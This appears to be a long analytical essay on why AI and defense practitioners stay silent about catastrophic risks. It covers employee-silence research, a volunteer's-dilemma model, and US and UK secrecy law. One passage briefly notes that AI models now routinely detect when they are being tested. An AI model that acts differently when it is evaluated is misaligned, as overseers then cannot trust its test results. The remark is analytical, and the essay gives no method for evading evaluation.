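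For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork in the late 1980s among nuclear weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Many were political liberals, and most were at ease with their work because they believed nuclear deterrence prevented war. Gusterson thought nuclear tests helped to create this confidence. A scientist spent months preparing a device, worried that it would fail, and then saw it explode as predicted. After enough tests, the weapons came to seem controllable. Gusterson believed the scientists had learned their confidence, just as the protesters outside the gates had learned their fear. He did not think the scientists were secretly terrified.

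If military AI has a similar culture, its engineers would express sincere calm even in an anonymous survey. Frontier AI companies have so far shown the opposite pattern. Samuel Marks of Anthropic observed that more senior colleagues were more worried, whereas Gusterson's account suggests that experience would reassure them. The difference is probably that bomb tests confirmed their designers' predictions, while AI researchers keep being surprised by their models. But some Anthropic staff believe that a less careful company would otherwise develop the technology first, which is similar to Livermore's moral argument. Both arguments let people keep working on something they consider dangerous.

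Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how engineers can know about a fault and stop seeing it as a warning. Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. After some flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded the seals, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, calculated that a safety margin remained, and classified the erosion as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they had a precedent for accepting it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart and seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and believed their judgments were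 sound.

She knew the outcome when she wrote, and nobody writes a similar book about tolerated faults that never kill anyone. It still seems plausible that people working on AI get used to warning signs in the same way. Models that can detect when they are being tested would once have alarmed a safety team, but they are now routine. NASA could at least recover the boosters and measure the damage after each flight. The makers of missile-warning software may never see it used in a real attack, so they can infer little about how it would perform from years without an accident.

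Vaughan's case also suggests that people who expect no catastrophe can still have something to disclose. Years before the accident, the engineers had measurements that an outside inspector would have wanted to see, but most of the engineers would not have thought of these as a secret worth revealing.

### Is the talk of extinction marketing?

Some critics suspect the opposite, that AI companies profess fears they don't hold. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and it could encourage regulations that only rich companies can afford to follow. Skeptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues noted that frontier companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

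Politicians more often call the warnings alarmist. In October 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to complain of "panic-inducing commentary" (Stan, 2026, *Senator Bernie Moreno accuses Anthropic's Amodei of 'alarmist' AI talk*). He could not understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product that might lead to their extinction. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already dismissed the September warnings as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He thought markets, industry collaboration and work with government could reduce the harms. At least one senior defense official has therefore publicly expressed disbelief, although his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the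 time.

Moreno's letter casts doubt on the marketing theory, since he treats the warnings as a reason not to buy the shares. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, went further and said the share sale must wait until someone had investigated the claims. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the dispute, had given up his shares in the company.

The companies with the most to sell are not the most eager to spread fear about AI, which suggests that fear does not help sell it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, found in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks while the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not. DeepSeek did not discuss them at all, though the Chinese government had told it not to talk to the media without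 approval.

Sam Altman of OpenAI is harder to interpret. He asked the US Senate for federal licensing in 2023 but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the November edition of the same Future of Life Institute indicator. He may have changed his mind about the risk or about regulation, or he may have talked about danger only while it was useful.

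Marketing may therefore explain some executives' speeches, but it doesn't explain staff beliefs well. It can't explain why researchers with no AI company shares also give substantial risk estimates in surveys, or why employees say the same things to reporters anonymously. But sincere people can be wrong. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies, so the alarm inside those companies partly reflects who applies for the jobs. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

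### Telling disbelief from suppressed belief

A randomized survey would be the most direct test of whether quiet practitioners are unworried or hiding a worry. It would ask a group of them to estimate the risk, with each person randomly assigned to answer anonymously or by name. The anonymous estimates should be higher if people are suppressing their beliefs, and the two sets should match if the group doesn't believe in the danger.

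The anonymous signatures in akrolsmir's copy of "Pacing the Frontier" show that some people will endorse a warning only if they are not named. They do not show how many colleagues agreed with the statement but did not sign it. For officers, the closest evidence is Lushenko's finding that they may approve systems they distrust.

Practitioners with a security clearance may not believe a promise of anonymity. Survey researchers can address this with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have seen a fault that could contribute to mass deaths." If the first half average 2.0 and the second half 2.3, then about 30% of respondents have seen such a fault, but hardly anyone has revealed whether they have. Researchers could then compare the 30% with the share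 who admit it when asked directly.

Researchers could also look at what people say after they retire, leave a company or receive permission to speak. People who expected a catastrophe but kept quiet should then say so, while those who did not expect one should still say they don't. Because worried people are more likely to leave, researchers would have to compare each person's statements before and after the change. Old internal records are better evidence, because an engineer who asked for more tests or argued for a delay was worried at the time, whatever they said in public.

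None of these methods would detect engineers like those at NASA who had sincerely accepted the eroded seals. Such engineers would report low risk both anonymously and after retiring, and they would call the fault acceptable in their memos. An outsider would have to reassess the test results to find the danger.

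## Why do employees keep concerns to themselves?

Many people who notice a problem at work never mention it to anyone who could fix it, even when no law or contract stops them. Management researchers have studied this silence mainly in offices, factories and hospitals, and their results give a rough idea of how common it is likely to be in any organization. If bankers routinely keep quiet about problems they consider important, we don't need a special theory to explain why some weapons engineers do the same.

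### How managers teach people to keep quiet

In *Organizational silence* (2000), the management scholars Morrison and Milliken set out to explain why most people in an organization withhold information about its problems at the same time. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of their theory, traces this silence to the fears and beliefs of senior managers. Most people dislike criticism, but managers find it more threatening and less believable when it comes from subordinates. They may also assume, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is a sign of trouble.

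Managers who think this way make decisions among themselves and rarely ask for feedback. When an employee objects to a planned change, these managers assume that the employee has misunderstood it or feels threatened by it. Employees notice this, discuss it with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Some then become less committed to the organization, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. The managers may also interpret employees' silence as agreement.

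Employees can be wrong about the danger of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may infer that the dissent was the reason, and as the story spreads, people come to believe that the company punishes critics. Something similar could have happened after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety employees in 2026. Colleagues who can't tell whose account is right may keep quiet, even if the company is telling the truth.

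Morrison and Milliken built this theory from earlier research on feedback and group decisions. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that managers' fears were the cause.

The theory predicts more silence in organizations with many layers of management and a strong emphasis on control. It predicts the same where staff are similar, stay a long time and depend on each other's work, because they then form a shared view of what is safe to say. An army fits most of this description and a young, fast-growing AI company fits less of it, though the company's researchers may be just as similar and work just as closely together. This difference might help explain why AI researchers share opinions more freely than officers seem to, but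 so could the secrecy rules that bind officers.

### What people are afraid of

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying part-time for a business degree about times they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Thirty-four had felt this way at least once about an issue they thought important. Most of the concerns they kept quiet about were ordinary, such as the competence of a colleague or boss (15 people) or how the organization worked (14), while eight people mentioned ethics or fairness.

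The 34 make up 85% of the sample, close to the 82% of AI workers in Movchan Agency's survey who had kept quiet in a meeting. The two questions differ, and 40 business students are a small and unusual group, but the comparison gives no reason to think that AI workers are quieter than other professionals.

The interviewees could give more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Interviewees who gave it, out of 40 |
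|---|---|
| Being junior, new or inexperienced | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of losing the job, a promotion or good assignments | 9 |
| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

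Among employees' reasons for staying silent, punishment by the employer ranks below several fears about what other people will think. One consultant worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues suggest how a bad label can end a career. Suppose an engineer becomes known for raising alarms about missile-warning software. Colleagues start to hear even a request for clarification as another alarm. They stop inviting the engineer to design reviews and become slower to share test data. The engineer's work then gets worse, so a poor performance rating would be accurate. This is hard to prevent with a law against retaliation, because it can happen without a manager punishing anyone.

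### Unwritten rules

Employees may stay silent without ever deciding to, and then they have no decision to describe to an interviewer. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for beliefs about speaking up that people hardly notice because they take them for granted. They first interviewed more than 230 employees at all levels of a multinational technology company, as Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. They then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. In two further studies, they developed questions to measure five of the beliefs and found that these beliefs helped predict who would stay silent, even after accounting for other known factors.

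Agility Visual reproduces the wording of several of the beliefs:

- People shouldn't speak up about problems unless they have clear solutions.
- Nobody should make a manager look bad in front of a group by speaking up without warning the manager first.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- Organizations are more likely to reward people for going along quietly than for suggesting improvements.

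People can follow these rules without feeling afraid. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". The rules can also suppress helpful suggestions. The researchers were surprised that employees at the technology company held back ideas for improving their work as well as complaints about it.

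The demand for solutions makes it especially hard to warn about catastrophe. An engineer who has seen warning software mistake one satellite launch for an attack has no statistics on accidental nuclear war and no design for a better system. A safety researcher at an AI company can't offer a proven method for controlling a superintelligence, because none exists. Both could reasonably feel they should wait until they know more. A public warning would also break the rules against embarrassing the boss, and in front of many more people than at a meeting.

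### Loyalty and futility

In *Do I Hear the Whistle…?*, Knoll and van Dick (2013) distinguished four motives for silence and wrote a questionnaire to measure them. In *International differences in employee silence motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) adapted it into 21 languages and gave it to 8,222 employees in 33 countries. A higher average in the table means respondents reported more silence for that motive.

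| Motive | Researchers' term | What the missile-warning engineer might think | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting other people | Prosocial silence | "My team would lose the contract." | 3.60 |
| Futility | Acquiescent silence | "They have already decided to use it." | 3.53 |
| Fear | Quiescent silence | "I would never get promoted." | 3.21 |
| Selfishness | Opportunistic silence | "If I report it, I'll have to fix it." | 2.58 |

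Fear ranked third among the motives for silence. The low score for selfishness is less reliable because few people like to admit to it, even in a questionnaire. The motives also overlap. People who reported more silence out of fear also tended to report more silence because they thought speaking up was futile, with a correlation of 0.63.

The high score for protecting others suggests that some practitioners keep quiet out of loyalty. Someone who thinks their AI company is more careful than its rivals might withhold an embarrassing test result to avoid helping those rivals. An engineer at a defense contractor might worry about undermining soldiers' confidence in a system they have to use. Both may be mistaken, but a promise of job protection would not be enough to make either of them speak.

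The expectation that speaking up won't help probably matters even more when people consider going outside the organization. In the AIWI survey of frontier company staff described earlier, no respondent was confident that regulators would understand a report and act on it. An employee with that view has little reason to accept even a small risk by reporting.

Knoll and colleagues also compared countries by power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is shared unequally. Employees in countries with high power distance reported more silence motivated by a sense of futility and by a wish to protect others, but power distance had no clear link with silence motivated by fear. When the researchers tested power distance alongside two other cultural traits, only its link with futility remained. The study compared countries rather than chains of command, so it offers only a hint about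 the armed forces. It suggests that junior officers who keep quiet may do so because they expect to be ignored, rather than because they fear the consequences of speaking up.

### Talking freely and still holding back

How often employees speak up is a poor guide to how much they withhold. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between the two.

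The two behaviors also have different main causes. Voice depended more on whether people thought they could make a difference, while silence depended more on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without punishment or humiliation. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed a group of employees over six months. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis covering 63,134 employees, similarly found that psychological safety explained much of the variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy explained more of the variation in voice.

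At AI companies, then, public outspokenness is a poor measure of how much staff hold back. A researcher may write about human extinction under their own name in the hope of influencing Congress, and still not tell their manager about a botched safety test. Staff spoke out a great deal in the posts and open letters of 2026, but they may also have kept many concerns to themselves, apart from any that confidentiality agreements barred them from sharing.

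### When everybody knows

A fault that many employees know about may still go unreported, even though only one of them has to speak. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that the more widely a piece of information was known among employees, the less responsible each of them felt for telling a manager.

Employees may say nothing about a concern because they assume a colleague will raise it, even if they feel safe and think speaking up would help. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (Maryland Smith Research, 2019) describes how Hussain and colleagues studied 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three studies, the effect remained after the researchers accounted for how safe and how useful people thought it was to speak. The researchers expected this silence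 to be most common when an employee's colleagues got on well with management, because those colleagues would seem well placed to raise the matter.

When more people know about a problem, each is less likely to speak, but there are also more people who might, so the chance that at least one speaks could rise or fall. The volunteer's dilemma, a problem in game theory, gives one answer. Suppose n engineers all know the missile-warning software is faulty. If at least one of them tells the program's director, the director fixes it, and every engineer gains a benefit b. Each engineer who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. Every engineer would rather speak than have nobody speak, but would most like someone else to do it.

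An engineer who speaks gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b, unless all the others stay silent too. If each engineer stays silent with probability q, the chance that the other n − 1 all do so is q^(n−1), and silence is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone behaves alike and nobody gains by changing, the two options must be equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

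This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody speaks is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If speaking costs half of what an engineer gains from the repair, so that c/b is 0.5, the results are:

| Engineers who know | Chance that a given engineer speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | Almost 50% |

Silence becomes more likely as more engineers witness a fault. Each engineer speaks up just often enough that every engineer faces a 50% risk that none of the others will report it. If the risk were lower, an engineer would leave the report to the others, and if it were higher, the engineer would speak up.

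What an engineer loses by speaking matters more than the number of witnesses. If that loss falls to a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody speaks is 1% for two engineers, 8% for ten and 10% for a hundred.

The ratio c/b need not be tiny even when the danger is a nuclear war, because b includes only the expected gain from the warning. If an engineer thinks a report has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a war, b is one ten-thousandth of the gain from avoiding that war, while the damage to their career may be close to certain. Most of the people a warning would save are also strangers, whose lives count in b only as far as the engineer cares about them.

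The model assumes that all the engineers know about the fault and know how many others do. They stand to gain and lose the same amounts, decide at the same time without talking to each other, and get no satisfaction from doing the right thing. In real teams, people talk, and some care more than others or have less to lose, which often helps. The game also has equilibria in which one particular engineer always speaks and the rest never do. Making one person responsible for reporting faults can steer a team toward such an equilibrium, although the others may then say nothing if that person fails to act.

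Another assumption is that one speaker is enough. Suppose instead that the director dismisses a single complaint as eccentric but believes two. An engineer's decision to speak then matters only if exactly one of the others also speaks. With ten engineers who each speak with probability p, the chance of this is 9p(1−p)^8. Because the harm to an engineer from speaking is half the benefit of convincing the director, speaking is worthwhile only if this chance is at least 50%. It never exceeds 39%, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to stay silent.

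If speaking does less harm to the speaker, the warning can succeed, but it may still fail. When that harm is a fifth of the benefit, one equilibrium has each of the ten engineers speaking with a probability of 27%, and the warning fails 21% of the time. (It would fail 17% of the time if one speaker were enough.) Universal silence is still an equilibrium too, because a lone speaker would suffer the harm and achieve nothing. The engineers all end up silent if they expect each colleague to speak with a probability below about 3%. Whether anyone warns the director can therefore depend on how likely the engineers think their colleagues are to speak.

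A joint letter can get around this problem. Its organizers can collect names privately and publish them only when there are enough, so that nobody has to speak alone. Signing as a group is probably safer too, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than several hundred. Joint letters help most with sharing opinions, because engineers who reveal a classified trial result together have all still broken the law.

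### When each person feels alone

The engineers in the game know that their colleagues have seen the fault, but real employees often have to guess what their colleagues think, and they may guess wrong. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but each believes that the others don't share it. At a meeting about the missile-warning software, every engineer might be worried but try to look calm. Each then sees calm colleagues, concludes that the fault can't be serious, and becomes more reluctant to mention it.

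Interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that employees who keep quiet usually know that colleagues share their concern. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted unclear answers as a "no", so the true number may be higher.

Hans Christian Andersen's story about the emperor's new clothes is a common illustration of pluralistic ignorance. Morrison and Milliken tell a version about a naked chief executive, but their employees talk about it in private and know that their colleagues can see it too. This is closer to what the MIT philosopher Sam Berstler calls an open secret. According to ScienceBlog, Berstler thinks people who keep an open secret avoid the subject and don't acknowledge that they are avoiding it, so nobody can suggest discussing it.

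Under pluralistic ignorance, a joint letter tells people something they didn't know, which is how many others are worried. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" who hoped to establish common knowledge had something like this in mind. When the worry is already an open secret, a letter mainly makes it harder for people to keep pretending not to know.

Joint letters could even make specific disclosures less likely. Employees who each believe they are the only one on their team who is worried may doubt their own judgment, but they can't expect anyone else to report the problem. If a letter then shows that hundreds of colleagues are worried too, they may trust their judgment more and feel less responsible for acting on it. No study described here has tested this, but it follows from the bystander effect that Hussain and colleagues measured. An organization that wanted facts as well as opinions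 would still have to ask particular people for those facts.

### From ordinary problems to catastrophic ones

Most of this research is about everyday problems, such as a colleague who does no work. Morrison's later review of 158 papers, *Employee Voice and Silence*, notes that the standard questionnaires don't cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, so researchers know little about the cases in which silence does the most harm. The research applies even less directly to public warnings about extreme risks.

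According to the same review, making a suggestion tends to leave employees feeling proud, whereas pointing out a problem makes them more anxious. Supervisors also give more credit to employees with higher status, even when those with lower status speak up more often. Junior employees often run the tests, and one who finds a worrying result is at a disadvantage for both reasons.

Hospital studies are closer to the subject because mistakes there can kill. Edmondson recalls in HR Magazine that, in her early research on nursing teams, nurses in the best teams felt able to talk about medical errors, while those in less effective teams kept quiet about errors they had seen. *I feel I have no voice*, on hospital doctors in Ireland, describes a "deaf effect", in which an organization neither hears nor acts on calls for change. Doctors in such an organization could reasonably conclude that speaking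 up is futile.

A nurse who reports a wrong dose knows what happened and what it can do to a patient, while practitioners who fear a catastrophe are usually much less sure. Edmondson describes a study of American manufacturing and service companies in which people were more willing to share knowledge they felt confident about. In teams with high psychological safety, however, people spoke up even when they lacked confidence. This may be the most useful finding for catastrophic risk, since an organization that waits for its engineers to be certain will get their warnings very late.

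Research on the armed forces could narrow the gap further, but *Confronting Co-workers* is about military personnel who challenge their peers over undesirable behavior. A soldier who tells another to follow a procedure is speaking to someone of similar rank about a rule they both know, which is very different from telling a general that a weapon could start a war.

There is some evidence that people will tell an outsider what they don't tell their managers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. Citing earlier research on audits, they suggest that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management. But they also list self-censorship as an obstacle, because employees may be just as guarded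 with a reviewer their company has hired.

Speaking to the public removes some of the fears in these studies and adds others. Newspaper readers can't exclude an engineer from a design review, but the engineer's colleagues can, and they will read the newspaper too. The engineer also loses control over what happens next. A manager who hears about a false alarm can ask for more tests, whereas a newspaper may present the same result as proof that the system nearly started a war. Someone with access to classified information also risks prison, which none of the business students had to consider.

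## What may a person with a security clearance say?

A security clearance is a government's judgment that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information. In the United States, people with a clearance may say in general terms that they think something is dangerous, but they may not reveal the classified information behind that opinion. They often have to show an article to the government before anyone else reads it. Penalties for breaking these rules range from losing the clearance, which in defense often means losing the job, to years in prison.

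### How information becomes classified

The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, directly or by delegation from the president.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
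- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, military operations and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems".
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

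An engineer who writes up a failed trial seldom decides whether the result is secret. The engineer usually copies the marking of a source document or follows a classification guide, in which officials list in advance what is secret about a program. If the guide for the armed border system described earlier classifies its error rates as Secret, any report that contains an error rate is also Secret, whether the rate is high or low.

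The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Because the ban concerns the official's purpose, it usually wouldn't prevent the result of a failed trial from being classified. A report that the border system mistakes warning shots for an attack would embarrass the office that bought the system, but an enemy could also use it to learn how to provoke the system. An official could truthfully give that danger as the reason for classifying the report, and an outsider would have great difficulty proving that embarrassment mattered more. The ban is more useful against secrecy about conduct, for example if managers skipped a test to meet a deadline. Even then, the record of the skipped test may also describe the weakness that nobody tested.

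Under the order, those with authorized access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must offer them an impartial review, protect them from retribution and tell them about their right to appeal to an interagency panel. An engineer still at the border program could use this process to argue that the public should know about the warning shots. If the challenge failed, the secrecy would still end eventually. Officials who can't set an earlier date normally mark information for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive, though by then the army would probably have replaced the software.

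### Why most people see only part of the picture

A person with a clearance may read classified information at that level only if they have also signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information for their work. Officials can restrict exceptionally sensitive work further by placing it in a special access program, which they must keep to a reasonably small number of people.

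These limits reduce the harm that one spy or careless employee can do, but they also make catastrophic risks harder to recognize. An engineer who tests the border system's sensor may know how often it misreads a warning shot, but not where the army plans to deploy it. The officer who plans the deployment may have seen only a summary of the tests. An intelligence analyst may know that soldiers across the border fire warning shots every week, but never have heard of the new system. Together, these conditions could cause an accidental war, yet each person could honestly report seeing nothing alarming.

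An alarmed engineer also can't rule out that another office has already fixed the fault, or has told commanders to keep the system switched off near the border. A responsible person might hesitate to go public with such incomplete information, even if the law allowed it.

### A promise for life

People with access to classified information sign Standard Form 312, a contract with the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reported that nearly 5 million people had to sign it as of around 2013. Signers promise not to reveal classified information without authorization, including when it is spoken or unmarked. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing.

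Under the executive order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information should leave it unclassified, although nobody can enforce this in court. But a signer of the agreement who is unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorized official before repeating it, so uncertainty favors silence.

In the 1980s the boundary was even less clear because some of these agreements also covered "classifiable" information, which could include facts that nobody had marked as classified. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the government replaced one such form in March 1988 with a version that dropped the word but still required signers to submit their writing for review.

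The government can sue a signer who breaks the agreement and take any money the signer earned from the disclosure. Criminal penalties come from other laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. Under that act, a person who willfully passes information about national defense to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offense. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure caused harm, and courts have not accepted the defense that the public needed to know. In 2021, a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes.

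Much unclassified information still cannot be freely published. Agencies call it controlled unclassified information, and it includes technical data under export controls and some details of how weapons perform. Leaking it is less risky for the leaker than leaking classified information, but it can still bring administrative or criminal punishment. Contracts can also limit what employees of defense suppliers may say.

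AI company staff who need a clearance for their employer's work on classified networks sign the same agreement as other clearance holders. It doesn't stop them from discussing human extinction, but it still applies if they return to work on a chatbot or move to a university. Many more AI researchers could come under these rules if the government took over the development of the most advanced systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines that possibility and recommends a formal channel for dissent, in which a surrogate presents a worried researcher's case so that the researcher can stay anonymous.

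Britain relies more on criminal law than on contracts. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit an offense if they reveal anything about their work without permission, even if the disclosure is harmless. For soldiers, other officials and contractors, disclosing defense information is a crime only if it causes damage, for instance to the armed forces' capability. The maximum sentence is two years. A British weapons tester therefore faces a much shorter sentence than an American one, and prosecutors have more to prove. But the tester couldn't argue that the disclosure served the public interest, as the country's highest court confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended such a defense in 2020, but Parliament left it out of the National Security Act 2023.

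### Who reads the draft first

Standard Form 312 does not generally require people to submit their writing for review before publication. People who see especially sensitive intelligence sign an additional agreement that does. Under Pentagon policy, former personnel and contractors are to use the department's review process for writing that might reveal secrets. Serving staff may also have to show that their text is consistent with the department's policies.

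The leading case on prepublication review is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it for review, although he had signed an agreement to do so. The government didn't argue that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from it. Six justices held that former officers can misjudge what is harmful, and that foreign sources would stop trusting an agency whose staff decided this for themselves. The three dissenters objected that the Court was punishing Snepp severely for a book that revealed no secrets.

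Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that its rules were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for clearance to publish a book on the abuse of prisoners. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted that the five had enough at stake to sue but held that the rules were reasonable under *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

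In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another appeals court held that the CIA could not stop former staff from publishing unclassified material or information they had obtained from public sources. That rule is easy to apply to someone who learned a fact only from a newspaper, but harder to apply to someone who saw it in a secret file and later read it in a newspaper.

### A tester's article

In a hypothetical case, a former tester of the border system writes an opinion article arguing that the army should not deploy it unless a human approves each shot. In a secret trial, the tester saw the system mistake warning shots for an attack. A university team has since published a paper on the same weakness in a similar sensor, and a newspaper, citing unnamed officials, has reported that the army's system has it too. The tester submits the draft to the Pentagon.

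| Sentence in the draft | How the tester knows | What a reviewer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| "A person should approve every shot." | Own judgment | Clear it |
| "University researchers found that a sensor like this one mistakes warning shots for aimed fire." | The public paper | Clear it, unless the rest of the article connects it to a secret |
| "A newspaper has reported that the army's system makes this mistake." | The newspaper and the secret trial | Hard to predict |
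| "I can confirm that the newspaper is right." | The secret trial | Delete it |
| "It happened in 9 of our 40 trials." | The secret trial | Delete it |

Repeating a newspaper story based on a leak is difficult for someone with a clearance, because a leak doesn't declassify anything under the executive order. The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* allows signers to quote a public source "in the abstract" but treats confirming its accuracy as a new unauthorized disclosure. An outsider can repeat the story without adding to it, but if a former tester of the system repeats it while arguing against deployment, readers will suspect that the tester knows it to be true.

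Courts have taken this kind of confirmation seriously. The former CIA officer Valerie Plame Wilson wanted to publish the dates of her early service, which anyone could find in the Congressional Record. An appeals court ruled against her in 2009 because the agency had never officially released the dates.

Even the sentence about the university paper could cause trouble. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a secret that the separate facts do not. The paper describes a weakness, and the army's public budget might name the manufacturer of the sensor. An enemy who read both could learn which weapon to provoke.

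If the reviewer deletes too much, the tester can propose other wording, appeal within the department and then sue. The executive order's procedure for challenging a classification doesn't cover documents submitted for prepublication review. Judges also tend to defer to the government on what would damage national security. If a contract required the tester to submit the article and the tester publishes it without clearance, the government can claim any fee paid for it under *Snepp*, even if the article turns out to be harmless.

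If the reviewer deletes the last three sentences, the remaining article gives an opinion and summarizes a university paper, which any well-informed outsider could have done. Readers may even conclude that the tester saw nothing worse in the trials, since someone with better evidence would presumably have used it.

### Where the boundary is unclear

The law clearly forbids the tester to reveal the number of failures but clearly permits the opinion about human approval. A cautious person may publish neither, because settling whether the material in between may be published could take months and a mistake could end a career.

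An agency can withdraw a clearance without proving a crime. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision. Prosecution is rare compared with losing a clearance, so an engineer whose next job also requires one has more reason to fear that a security official will doubt their judgment.

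Reviewers have reasons for caution too, which give them an incentive to cut more than the rules require. They may have to answer for clearing a sentence that turns out to help an enemy, but if they delete a harmless one, probably only the author will complain. Their cuts may often be right, though, because a reviewer may have information the tester was never allowed to see, such as evidence that an enemy is trying to exploit the sensor.

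Prepublication review can also help people speak. A tester who receives written approval can publish with little fear of punishment. Without access to review, testers would have to guess what they may publish. Delay is the more serious problem, because an article on whether to deploy a weapon loses most of its value if approval arrives after the deployment.

In an emergency, the executive order allows an agency head, or someone the head designates, to authorize sharing classified information with people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The tester could request this authorization but not act without it, and a fault that might start a war someday would be hard to present as an imminent threat. Cleared staff can also take a classified concern to certain officials inside the government, such as an inspector general.

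It is hard to know how many people avoid subjects they could lawfully discuss, because a review office can count the manuscripts it receives and the sentences it deletes but not the articles people decide not to write.

### The Pentagon's rules since 2025

Since 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has tightened its control over what staff say to outsiders. News coverage has tended not to distinguish measures that took effect from those that officials only drafted.

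The new rules on public events did take effect. In July 2025 the Defense Department suspended participation in think-tank events, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). Its spokesman said the public affairs office would vet every outside event defense officials were invited to, so that the department did not support forums that "run counter to the values of this administration", according to Bertuca's *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (2025).

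A September 15 memo made the restrictions more permanent. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes its wording as broad enough for the department to refuse events that could generate unfavorable news. Officials could, for example, reject an organization that had not shown "professionalism". On paper, the memo was more tolerant than the spokesman's statement in July, because it promised to engage with organizations that disagreed with the department. According to the Turkish outlet Harici, many events now needed written approval from the Pentagon's top public affairs office, with exceptions for air shows, parades and some industry sessions. The military had long required approval for some speeches, so the memo extended an existing practice. But Harici also reports that some officials avoided think tanks altogether while they waited for clearer guidance.

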